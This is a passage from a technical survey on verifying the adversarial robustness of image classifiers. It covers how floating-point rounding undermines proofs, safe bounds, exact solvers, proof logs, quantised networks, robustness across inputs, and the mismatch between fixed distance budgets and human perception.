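| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
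| Graphics card, standard library method | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd method rearranges the calculation to use fewer multiplications, but this makes rounding errors larger, and its results contradicted the most claims on both datasets. A proof can therefore hold for one version of the program and fail for another with the same weights.

The 82 cases do not mean that a quarter of robustness proofs are wrong. Jia and Rinard deliberately chose inputs close to the limit of provable robustness, where the worst margin within the budget is barely above zero and a minute error can change the label. Ordinary test images are rarely so close. Suppose rounding can shift the margin by a millionth, and the margin falls by 1 per unit of distance. Then the deployed program can contradict a correct proof only on images whose minimum adversarial distortion is within a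 millionth of the budget. If the minima of 10,000 images were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, the expected number in that range would be

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{10^{-6}}{0.2} = 0.05.$$

For an ordinary network tested at a fixed budget, rounding probably changes the adversarial error very little. This estimate assumes a small rounding error and a reasonable slope, neither of which is guaranteed.

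A proven minimum distance, by contrast, is always measured to a tie, where the margin is zero, so rounding in the deployed program will nearly always move that point slightly towards the original image or away from it. If rounding changes the margin by $e$ and the slope is $s$, the distance changes by roughly $e/s$. For the "7", this might turn 0.0461 into 0.0460999. That hardly matters when comparing attacks or networks, but the last digits of a certified minimum do not apply to the deployed program.

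An incomplete verifier has a buffer against rounding error that a complete one lacks. CROWN, which propagates bounds without branching, certified 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original MNIST images but none of the versions they had chosen near the limit, while MIPVerify certified all of those versions. CROWN's relaxation is loose, so it stops certifying images before the margin is small enough for rounding to matter. This protection is accidental and not guaranteed, and Jia and Rinard were also able to build a network for which CROWN's claim was wrong.

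Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that a specially built network's actual robustness can differ radically from what a complete verifier computes. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a correct proof about the exact network need not hold for the deployed program, and none of the verifiers they tested was reliable for deployed programs.

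These results matter most when the network's supplier has a reason to deceive the certifier. A regulator who accepts a network from a stranger cannot treat a verifier's "robust" result as settled. Researchers who trained the network themselves have much less reason to worry about a planted discrepancy, since training is unlikely to produce one by chance. Smaller errors do occur without anyone trying to cause them, however. Jia and Rinard mention that other researchers had seen both Reluplex and MIPVerify occasionally give incorrect results on large benchmarks.

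### Safety margins

The precaution that needs the least extra computation is to prove slightly more than one claims. One can verify a network at a budget of 0.1 and claim robustness only up to 0.09999, or require the margin to stay above a small positive number $\tau$ instead of zero. In the one-ReLU network, the second approach lowers the certified distance from 0.2 to $0.2 - \tau/5$. The precaution adds computing time only on images close to the limit.

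For an ordinary network, such a buffer is probably larger than the rounding errors of both the solver and the deployed program, but it can't guarantee this without a known bound on those errors. Jia and Rinard object that the true and claimed distances may differ by far more than any buffer chosen by guesswork, and that whoever built the network can rescale its scores however they like. They also mention that MIPVerify had returned "not a number" on some pruned networks, a failure that no buffer can prevent.

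A textbook bound on rounding error allows a more rigorous choice of $\tau$. If a program directly adds $n$ products in any order, the result differs from the true sum by at most about $n\,\eta$ times the sum of the products' absolute values, where $\eta$ is the largest relative error of a single rounding, about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in single precision. For a unit with 784 inputs, this is about 0.00005 times that sum. One can carry this error bound through the later layers, much as interval arithmetic carries ranges, and require the final margin to exceed the result. The actual error is usually far smaller, so the certified distance ends up somewhat shorter than necessary, especially in deep networks. The bound also doesn't apply to the Winograd method, which adds different quantities.

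### Making the lower bound safe

The solver's own rounding errors have a better remedy. The lower bound in each branch comes from multiplying the constraints by non-negative numbers and adding them, so that everything except the distance cancels. A floating-point solver finds these multipliers only approximately, so the other terms don't quite cancel. In 2004, Neumaier and Shcherbina showed how to correct the bound for this error without finding better multipliers.

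The "on" branch of the one-ReLU network shows how the repair works. The correct multipliers are 1, 0.2 and 1.2, and they prove that $d \geq 0.2$. Suppose the solver returns 1.1999 instead of 1.2. Adding the constraints now gives

$$d + 0.0001x + 0.0001y \geq 0.20004.$$

If the solver ignores the two small terms, it reports a lower bound of 0.20004, which is too high because there is a tie at exactly 0.2. Since $x$ is at most 1 and $y$ is at most 0.4, the small terms add up to at most 0.00014. Subtracting this from the reported bound gives a valid bound, $d \geq 0.1999$.

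For the general case, write the linear programme again as minimising $c^\top v$ subject to $Av \geq b$. For any $w \geq 0$, let $r = c - A^\top w$ be what fails to cancel. Then

$$c^\top v = w^\top A v + r^\top v \;\geq\; w^\top b - \sum_j |r_j|\, V_j,$$

where $V_j$ is the largest absolute value that variable $j$ can take. The computer rounds each step of this calculation in the direction that makes the final bound smaller, which is called directed rounding. The result is a true lower bound for any non-negative $w$, however inaccurate the solver was. The method needs a finite $V_j$ for every variable with a nonzero $r_j$. That suits neural networks well, because pixels lie between 0 and 1 and the encoding already requires bounds on every ReLU.

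*AI-Assisted Discovery of Convex Relaxations via Dual Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to a wider class of problems, including semidefinite ones, so the idea could in principle make the previous section's semidefinite bounds safe too.

Recent results from other fields suggest that computing safe bounds is practical. *A Numerically-safe Branch-Price-and-Cut Algorithm for the Length-Constrained Cycle Partition Problem* (2026) compares a safe and an unsafe version of one solver on dividing a graph into short cycles. Each version solved 51 instances, the safe one in an average of 7.6 seconds and the unsafe one in 4.5, and their bounds agreed wherever both finished. *A Compact Weight-Space Integer Programming Formulation for Balanced Minimum Evolution* (2026), on reconstructing evolutionary trees, reports safe bounds that were below the solver's by a relative difference of at most $10^{-14}$.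 Ordinary floating-point bounds were therefore almost exactly right in both studies. Network programmes have different coefficients, so these figures are only a rough guide to them.

Safe bounds connect the solver's model to the exact network, provided that $l$ and $u$ are also calculated with directed rounding, but they do not cover the deployed program. Jia and Rinard suggest covering it by bounding the program's rounding errors too. However, Szász and colleagues show that directed rounding is guaranteed to enclose the program's output only if the bound calculation adds terms in the same order as the program, or in an order that gives the most extreme result. A certificate for the deployed program should therefore name the software, precision and hardware for which it holds.

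### Solving in exact fractions

A solver can also avoid rounding by storing every number as a fraction. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* introduced such a mode in November 2025, with all tolerances set to zero. It still does much of the work in floating-point arithmetic, with safe bounds like those above, and calls an exact linear-programming solver at selected points or when these bounds fail. To turn an approximate solution into an exact one, it fixes the yes/no variables at whole numbers and solves the remaining linear programme in fractions.

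On a benchmark of general mixed-integer problems with a two-hour limit, SCIP's developers compared the exact mode with ordinary SCIP, and with a reduced version of ordinary SCIP that lacks the features not yet available in exact mode:

| Mode | Runs solved (of 350) | Mean time on runs that all three solved |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 798 s |
| Floating point, same features | 235 | 223 s |
| Floating point, default | 342 | 118 s |

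The developers estimate that the exact mode takes three to four times as long overall when both modes use the same features, and about ten times as long as the default. Some of the difference comes from a larger search tree, because the exact mode can't yet use all the information from its trial branches and has to close the gap completely. None of the benchmark's figures are specific to neural networks. If the factor of ten applied to them too, UG100's 45,000 core-hours would become about 450,000, and many of its searches would no longer finish in time.

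The exact mode accepts only linear programmes, so it could find minima under L1 and L∞ but not L2, whose objective is quadratic. The bounds on each ReLU must also be computed exactly or rounded safely, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that existing verifiers did neither.

The exact solver should use the same binary weights as the deployed program, because writing them to a file as decimals with too few digits produces a slightly different network. *Lower Bounds for Minimum-Cardinality Infeasible Subsystems in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2026) describes a benchmark problem in which such differences reverse the answer. Two floating-point solvers reported that a set of 118 constraints had no solution. This is correct for the decimals as written in the file, and a proof with three nodes confirms it. But when the computer rounds those decimals to binary, exact arithmetic finds a solution,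 with values as large as $10^{24}$. Such values are possible because many of the variables have no finite bound. A reversal this extreme is unlikely in a network programme, where every variable is bounded.

Even a flawless exact result holds only for the network as computed without rounding. It would apply directly to the deployed program only if that program also computed in exact fractions, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that does.

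### Proof logs and their checkers

Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors, but a solver is a large program and may still contain bugs. A proof log, such as the one SCIP can write, lets a separate program check the result. In exact mode, SCIP writes the log in a format called VIPR and states the problem in fractions. This format has an ordinary checker and another with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Writing and checking the log takes no longer than solving the problem, so the total time at most doubles.

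The log does not cover presolving. SCIP can certify that step separately, but only for problems with yes/no variables and whole-number data. This excludes network programmes, which contain continuous pixels and fractional weights. The log also doesn't show whether the programme represents the network correctly. If a ReLU's bounds are too narrow or a weight was copied incorrectly, every step will pass the check and the certified distance can still be wrong.

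Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, produces proof trees of the kind described earlier directly for neural networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's built-in checker can catch many bugs but is subject to rounding errors because it uses floating-point arithmetic. Researchers have therefore written a more reliable checker in Imandra, a language that also supports proofs about programs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this checker the first certified proof checker for neural network verification. The paper describes proving a mature verifier correct as close to infeasible, because such a verifier is a complex library that runs on several platforms.

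The main drawback is the size of the proof. According to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025), it depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, and storing the proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks. The search for the nearest "9" to the MNIST "7" had a tree of 2,020 nodes, about half of them leaves, and an L∞ programme for that network has roughly 1,800 distance and ReLU constraints. A proof with one multiplier per constraint at each leaf would contain about 1.8 million numbers, many of them zero. That is easy to store, but a search with 50,000 nodes on a larger network would need many times more.

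An exact checker can use a log from either system to verify that the lower bound holds for the exact network, provided the log starts from the correct weights. The proof does not cover rounding in the deployed program.

### Testing the verifier

Proof logs are not available for most fast verifiers, so their users have to rely on tests. A simple test is to run strong attacks on every input the verifier has certified. A single success inside the certified distance disproves the claim, and if the attack uses the deployed program, the test covers every step from the weights to the final label. Tjeng and colleagues' results passed a check of this kind, since their solver found an adversarial example for every image on which PGD had succeeded.

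The planted examples in SoundnessBench are a harder test because attacks usually miss them, but the tester knows where they are. The false proofs they exposed came from software bugs, so coding mistakes may cause wrong certificates more often than rounding does, at least on networks not built to exploit rounding.

Such tests take little computation compared with the proofs. They can expose errors in a verifier, but a verifier that passes may still get its next answer wrong. For example, a test in double precision is weak evidence about a program that runs in single precision.

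### Networks without rounding error

The remaining option is to change the network so that the deployed program computes exactly what the proof assumes. A quantised network restricts its weights and unit outputs to evenly spaced values. If the outputs are whole multiples of $s_0$ and the weights are whole multiples of $s_1$, every weighted sum is a multiple of $s_0 s_1$. When the program's rounding error is less than $s_0 s_1/2$, rounding the result to the nearest multiple recovers the true sum. Jia and Rinard propose this to eliminate the discrepancy between different programs.

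Rounding error may not arise at all when the weights and inputs are small whole numbers. If a unit has 784 inputs, and its weights and inputs are whole numbers between −128 and 127, the sum of their products can't exceed $784 \times 128^2$, about 12.8 million, in magnitude. Single precision represents every whole number up to about 16.8 million exactly, so a program that directly adds the products gets the same answer in any order and on any hardware. The binarised networks described earlier are an extreme case of small whole numbers, since their units output only +1 or −1.

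Quantisation removes the mismatch between the deployed program and the exact network. The solver still has tolerances, so a complete guarantee also needs safe bounds or exact arithmetic in its calculations. Whole-number margins help here too, because they cannot be 0.000001, and the optimisation problem can require a wrong class to win by at least 1 instead of merely tying.

Quantisation produces a different network, which may be less accurate than the original and whose minimum distances may differ from the original's. Rounding each unit's output to a permitted value also replaces its smooth slope with a series of steps. Each step may need its own yes/no variable, so the search can become much harder unless the network has very few levels. In 2020, Jia and Rinard considered the training and verification of quantised networks underexplored. In 2025, Szász and colleagues still described fixed-point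 arithmetic, a form of quantisation with a known limit on its rounding error, as an interesting alternative path to proofs that hold for deployed programs. They did not propose a practical verifier.

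## Other inputs, other changes and human judgement

Suppose a solver has correctly proved that, for one image of a "7", the nearest image classified as a "9" lies 0.0461 away under L∞. The proof covers only that image and that distance measure. It also counts every change of label as an error, although a large enough change can turn a "7" into a real "9". A security claim usually has to cover untested images and changes that L∞ measures badly, and it has to match what people see in the altered image.

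### How distances vary between inputs

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, measured how much the distance varies from image to image. They tested twelve fully connected, ordinarily trained MNIST networks on the first 100 training images and first 100 test images, excluding any that a network misclassified. For each image, they ran a complete verifier at L∞ budgets between 0.001 and 0.399, in steps of 0.002, and recorded the largest budget at which it proved that no perturbation could change the label. This budget is a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion, normally within 0.002 of it. Time-outs and memory errors widened the gap in 61 of the 2,301 cases.

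Five of the networks show the range of results on test images:

| Network | Accuracy | Mean distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| net | 99.6% | 0.038 | 0.005 |
| net_256x4 | 99.0% | 0.067 | 0.011 |
| net_256x6 | 97.8% | 0.064 | 0.001 |
| relu_4_1024 | 94.1% | 0.068 | 0.003 |
| nn | 75.7% | 0.027 | 0.001 |

The second and third networks have almost the same mean distance, but their smallest distances differ by a factor of eleven. An attacker who can choose which image to alter will look for the one with the smallest distance.

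Here too, the ranking depends on the budget. At a budget of 0.012, the network called net kept its label on 100% of training images, compared with 93% for relu_4_1024. At 0.04, relu_4_1024 did better, with 66% compared with 49% for net.

An image that is fragile for one network need not be fragile for another. The rank correlation between two networks' distances averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. Distances also differed significantly between digit classes in most of the MNIST cases that Bosman, Münz and colleagues examined.

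### What a sample can support

A sample of 100 images gives a decent estimate of the mean distance. For five of the networks, Bosman and colleagues repeated the measurement on 400 other training images, and the mean changed by at most 0.005. They also found no significant difference between training and test images. So the mean over a random sample is evidence about the average distance for other images from the same source.

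For eleven of the twelve networks, a statistical test did not reject the hypothesis that the distances follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. Bosman and colleagues suggest that this allows reasoning about unseen images. The evidence is much weaker for the most fragile images, because the test measures the largest gap between two cumulative curves, and one very fragile image in a hundred moves such a curve by only 0.01.

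The log-normal distribution fits the lower tail badly in at least two cases. On training images, net_256x6 has a mean of 0.071, a standard deviation of 0.035 and a smallest recorded distance of 0.001, which normally means a true distance below 0.003. A log-normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation would produce a value that small less than once in ten billion images. A time-out could explain this value, but the same calculation for relu_9_200 gives its smallest distance a probability of about one in seven million. The fitted curve may describe typical images well, but it is unreliable for estimating how rare images with very small distances are.

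A safer inference makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution of distances. If a share $p$ of all images have a distance below some fixed $r$, the probability that $n$ random images all have distances of at least $r$ is $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 3\%$ and $n = 100$ this is 4.8%. So if 100 random images all have proven distances of at least $r$, we can be 95% confident that at most about 3% of such images have a distance below $r$.

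Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, extend this kind of argument to every distance and every level of confidence at once. They measure each sampled input's distance and the network's confidence, which is the softmax probability of the predicted class. If no sampled input has both a distance below $\rho$ and a confidence of at least $\kappa$, such inputs are provably rare. By their formula, it takes about 6,300 samples to show with 95% certainty that fewer than 1% of inputs are of this kind, compared with 299 for a single threshold fixed in advance. The number of samples needed does not depend on the size of the network or the image. But if the distances come from an attack instead of a solver, the guarantee covers only the adversarial examples that attack can find.

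Both bounds assume that future inputs come from the same source as the sample. An attacker who searches for the fragile 1% of inputs breaks that assumption, and so does a dirty camera lens. The sample is also difficult to obtain for networks that are harder to verify. On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD examples, the verifier could not answer any query for 62% of the test images.

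### Bounding robustness over all inputs

No useful classifier can be robust at every possible input, because some inputs lie right beside a decision boundary. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, 2024) therefore presents VHAGaR, a program that finds the smallest margin above which a given change cannot alter the label of any valid input.

In the one-ReLU network from earlier sections, for example, class A wins between the ties at 0.3 and 0.9. With a budget of 0.05, the vulnerable A inputs lie below 0.35 or above 0.85, and the largest margin among them is 0.25, at $x = 0.35$. Every input that class A wins by more than 0.25 is therefore safe, including the starting input of 0.5, whose margin is 0.4. The input 0.7 is also safe, because its nearest tie is 0.2 away, but its margin is only 0.2, so the threshold does not cover it. With a budget of 0.1,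 the input 0.4 becomes vulnerable. Its margin of 0.5 is the largest that class A reaches, so the guarantee no longer covers any class A input.

To compute the threshold for a real network, VHAGaR puts two copies of the network into one mixed-integer programme. The first copy receives the original input and the second receives the altered one, and both inputs are variables. The solver maximises the margin on the original input, subject to the altered input getting the wrong label. The problem is harder to solve than one with a fixed starting image, because it has twice as many ReLUs and fewer of them are stable. VHAGaR partly offsets this by deriving relations between matching units in the two copies, and by first running an attack that alters the original input as well as the perturbation.

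Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen allowed three hours for each pair of classes. The table gives average thresholds as percentages of the largest margin that any valid input can reach:

| Network | Change | Threshold lies between | Largest margin in the dataset | Time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 units, PGD training | L∞ up to 0.05 | 57% and 58% | 73% | 3.9 |
| same | L∞ up to 0.1 | 80% and 81% | 73% | 0.4 |
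| MNIST, 550 units | L∞ up to 0.05 | 23% and 44% | 30% | 180 |
| same | L∞ up to 0.1 | 49% and 59% | 30% | 166 |
| same | Rotation by 10° | 80% and 81% | 30% | 1.6 |
| MNIST, 2,077 units | L∞ up to 0.05 | 25% and 25% | 42% | 4.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), 550 units | L∞ up to 0.05 | 30% and 59% | 46% | 178 |

Some gaps are still wide after three hours, even though the networks are small. Marabou, run for comparison, did far worse: its upper bound exceeded 100% in every case listed, so it ruled nothing out.

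For rotation by 10°, the threshold is about 80%, while the most confidently classified images in the dataset reach about 30%. Going by these averages, the guarantee covers none of the dataset. Some of these images may still be robust, because the search includes every possible arrangement of pixels, and a single patch of noise with a large margin can set the threshold. *VeriFlow*, by Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, describes this as a general shortcoming of checks on the entire input space, which include meaningless inputs that never occur. Restricting the search to realistic images would help, but nobody has an exact formula for what makes an image realistic.

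### From one distance to another

A proven minimum under L∞ does restrict the minima under L1 and L2. For any change to $n$ pixels, the L2 size is at least the largest single change and at most $\sqrt{n}$ times it, while the L1 size is at most $n$ times it. Every misclassified input is at least $d_\infty$ away under L∞, and hence under the other two distances as well. The nearest one under L∞ also supplies an upper bound for each. So

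$$d_\infty \leq d_2 \leq \sqrt{n}\,d_\infty, \qquad d_\infty \leq d_1 \leq n\,d_\infty.$$

The "7" has 784 pixels, and its smallest L∞ change to a "9" is proven to be 0.0461. The smallest L2 change to a "9" is therefore between 0.0461 and 1.29, and the smallest L1 change is between 0.0461 and 36.1.

Narrowing these ranges requires knowing more about the network. For a linear classifier with no limits on brightness, all three minima are equal if only one pixel has a nonzero weight. If all the weights are equal, the best change under L∞ is spread evenly over the $n$ pixels, and the L2 and L1 minima are $\sqrt{n}$ and $n$ times the L∞ minimum.

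Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1 under L∞, so an L∞ proof that covers changes of up to 0.1 does not exclude a one-pixel attack. Proving robustness to attacks that change a limited number of pixels requires a separate verifier, such as the one in *FocusBranch*.

Everyday changes to an image can be large under L∞, L2 and L1. Brightening every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.25, if no pixel reaches its maximum value, is a change of 0.25 under L∞, 7 under L2 and 196 under L1. Moving a digit one pixel sideways can turn black pixels white along the edge of a stroke, which is a change of up to 1 under L∞. An L∞ certificate at 0.1 covers a uniform brightening of up to 0.1, but it does not cover the shift.

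One can write such changes into the programme instead. For brightness, a single variable $b$ replaces the 784 separate pixel changes, so that $x'_j = x_j + b$, with values limited to the range from 0 to 1. To check whole-pixel shifts of one known image, it is enough to run the network on each shifted copy. Rotation is harder because the pixel values depend on the sine and cosine of the angle. At a fixed angle, the rotated image is a linear function of the original, and VHAGaR supports only this case. A range of angles needs a relaxation or another method. Each proof covers only the change its formula describes, so a proof about brightness does not extend to a shadow across half the image.

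### Images with 256 brightness levels

The solver lets a pixel take any value between 0 and 1, but an ordinary image file stores each pixel as one of 256 levels, $0, 1/255, \dots, 1$. The stored images are a subset of those the solver considers, so the real-valued minimum is a lower bound on the minimum for stored images, and a proof of robustness also holds for them.

The adversarial image that the solver returns may stop being adversarial when its pixels are rounded to the stored levels, 0 to 255. In the one-ReLU network, consider an input at level 128, or about 0.502. The tie at 0.3 corresponds to level 76.5, which is not a whole level, so the nearest stored input with the wrong label is level 76. The minimum perturbation therefore rises from 51.5/255 to 52/255. In an image with many pixels, rounding moves each pixel by up to half a level, which can easily restore the original label.

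Under L∞, one can round the bound up if the original is a stored image, because its distance to any other stored image is a multiple of 1/255. A bound of 0.0461, which is 11.76 levels, becomes 12 levels, or 0.0471. This is still a lower bound, because there may be no misclassified stored image at that distance. Finding the exact minimum requires constraining each pixel to a whole number of levels, which adds 784 integer variables for MNIST.

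The difference matters most for the most fragile images. A real-valued minimum of 0.002, for example, is less than 0.0039, the smallest possible change to a stored image. An attacker who uploads a file therefore can't make a change that small, but one who supplies numbers directly to the network can.

### When people change their answer too

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, which is desirable only if the correct label also stays the same. The distance over which it can do so is limited, because the minimum distortions of two images with different labels cannot add up to more than the distance between the images. Otherwise, some image on the line between them would need both labels. Under L∞, no two images are more than 1 apart, so an image of a "3" and an image of a "5" cannot both have minimum distortions above 0.5. A change of up to 0.5 per pixel is enough to turn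 any image into uniform grey.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used slightly smaller budgets and looked for changes that alter the digit a person sees but not the classifier's answer. Their program started from an MNIST test image, searched for a close image of another digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changed the original towards it within the budget. It made 100 examples for each distance. One of the researchers also altered 50 test images by hand in an editor that enforced the limit.

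Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An example succeeded if at least 70% agreed on a label other than the original:

| Change | Made by program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ up to 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ up to 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| Few pixels (26 on average when successful) | 55% | not given |

Careless labelling cannot explain these numbers, because all the evaluators agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered images.

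On the successful examples at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new human label 33% of the time, while a network trained on PGD examples at the same budget never agreed with it.

The most striking case is a network whose designers had proved that it keeps the correct label on at least 87% of test images under any L∞ change up to 0.4. On the 100 program-made examples at that budget, it kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-made ones, it agreed with people on 12%. Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof is mathematically correct. The network kept the original label as certified, but for many of these images that label was wrong because the change had altered what people saw.

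Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure that solves this problem is as hard as classifying the images. Such a measure would have to place every image of a "3" closer to a given "3" than any image of another digit is, so one could use it to classify images perfectly by looking up the nearest labelled example.

### The case for small budgets

A small minimum is still a problem. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the smallest change that makes a human see a different digit. If the classifier changes its label at a distance below $\varepsilon^*$, people still see the original digit, so the classifier is wrong. Marro and Lombardi likewise call the usual definition a simplification of human perception that is adequate for a sufficiently small ε. Even a person deliberately redrawing digits succeeded on only 26% of images at 0.3, so the "9" found at 0.0461 from the "7" is almost certainly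 an error. Measuring distance is therefore a necessary test, because a classifier that fails it at a small budget has a real fault. A classifier that passes may still have other faults.

What counts as small depends on the images. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers, well above the budgets of 2/255 and 8/255 in the earlier tables. For photographs in general, Tramèr and colleagues mention a change of 16/255 that makes a cat look like a shower curtain, so a budget that is safe for most images may be too large for some.

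Their experiments also give evidence that even small budgets can have side effects. They trained networks on PGD examples at different budgets and tested them on the images whose human label had changed. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training reduced the problem, but networks trained for large budgets still did worse than the undefended one. So a classifier can pass the distance test at 0.1 and still be worse than an undefended one at noticing real changes of 0.3. Classifiers therefore need to be tested for both kinds of error, because lowering the budget removes only one objection.

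### Comparing classifiers by distance

A classifier that labels every image "shirt" has no adversarial examples, so its minimum distortion is infinite, but its accuracy on ten equally common classes is 10%. When a classifier gains robustness by losing less accuracy than this, the loss is harder to notice.

Zhao, Tsay and Kronqvist (2023), in *Model-based feature selection for neural networks*, used a mixed-integer programme to choose which pixels a network should receive. For each class, the programme finds a limited set of pixels that can drive a trained network's score for that class as high as possible. They then trained new networks on the chosen pixels alone and computed the smallest L∞ change to a randomly chosen wrong label for 100 test images. For a Fashion-MNIST network with two hidden layers of 40 units, the results were:

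| Pixels used | Accuracy | Mean minimum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 87.5% | 0.084 | 0.034 |
| 50 | 79.6% | 0.129 | 0.076 |

The mean minimum distance rose by about 54%. They report a rise of almost 90%, but that figure, 89.1%, is the average of the percentage increases for individual images. This average gives most weight to images that started with tiny distances, where a small absolute gain is a large percentage increase.

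The spread also more than doubled. One standard deviation below the mean is 0.050 for the full network and 0.053 for the reduced one, which suggests that the more fragile images gained little. The average can rise even when particular images do worse, as in the minima from Carlini and colleagues, where adversarial training made seven of 35 cases worse.

It is also unclear how much the careful choice of pixels contributed. Networks trained on 50 random pixels had an accuracy of 78.8%, nearly as high, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure distances for them. The gain may come simply from having fewer inputs, since an L∞ attacker can alter every pixel at once and only 50 now matter.

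The reduced network ignores the other 734 pixels, so someone could redraw 94% of the image without changing its answer. This counts as perfect robustness by any of the distances, but a person looking at the picture may see it as a serious error. A fair comparison should at least report accuracy beside the distances, use images that both networks classify correctly, and show the low end of the distribution as well as the mean.

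### Preprocessing, randomness and rejection

A deployed system is usually more than a network. Many systems rescale each image before classifying it, for example by subtracting an average brightness and dividing by a standard deviation. If the divisor is 0.25, every distance becomes four times as large, and a minimum of 0.2 measured after this step is a change of only 0.05 to the original pixels. In general, if a preprocessing step $g$ never enlarges a distance by more than a factor $K$, then

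$$d_{\text{before}} \geq \frac{d_{\text{after}}}{K}.$$

Some steps have no such factor. For example, converting an image to pure black and white can turn a change in a pixel's value from 0.49 to 0.51 into a change from 0 to 1. The optimisation programme then has to include the step itself, which in this case takes a yes/no variable for each pixel near the threshold.

A system that uses random numbers has no single decision function to certify, but one can estimate how common its errors are. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) estimates adversarial density, the share of inputs in a region that get the wrong label, and its software handles both deterministic and randomised networks within an hour. Density does not measure the distance to the nearest error. In the one-ReLU network, about 2.4% of inputs within 0.21 of the start get the wrong label, and an attacker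 needs only one of them. With 784 pixels, the density can be far too small for sampling to detect while a gradient attack still finds an example.

If a system can refuse to answer, the smallest adversarial perturbation depends on whether a refusal counts as a success for the attacker. Suppose the one-ReLU system refuses unless one class leads by at least 0.3. To cause a wrong answer, an attacker must now reach $x = 0.24$, where class B leads by 0.3, so the minimum rises from 0.2 to 0.26. But a change of only 0.1 takes the input to $x = 0.6$, and the system refuses just past that point. This may be acceptable if a refusal sends the image to a human, but if it stops a vehicle, 0.1 is the relevant distance.

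A system can use a VHAGaR threshold to reject inputs and gain a guarantee about the ones it accepts. With a budget of 0.05, the threshold in the one-ReLU network is 0.25 for both class A and class B. If the system rejects every input with a lead of 0.25 or less, no change within 0.05 can turn an accepted A into an accepted B. On real networks, however, such a rule might reject the entire dataset (see the table above).

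Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack avoids a global threshold by checking each input as it arrives. If an altered image lies within the budget of an original with a different label, that original is a neighbour that gets another label. An exact solver would find such a neighbour, and the system would flag the image. If a heuristic attack replaces the solver, every flagged image still has such a neighbour, but some altered images may get through. The exact version extends the guarantee to inputs nobody tested in advance, but it has to run the solver on each one.
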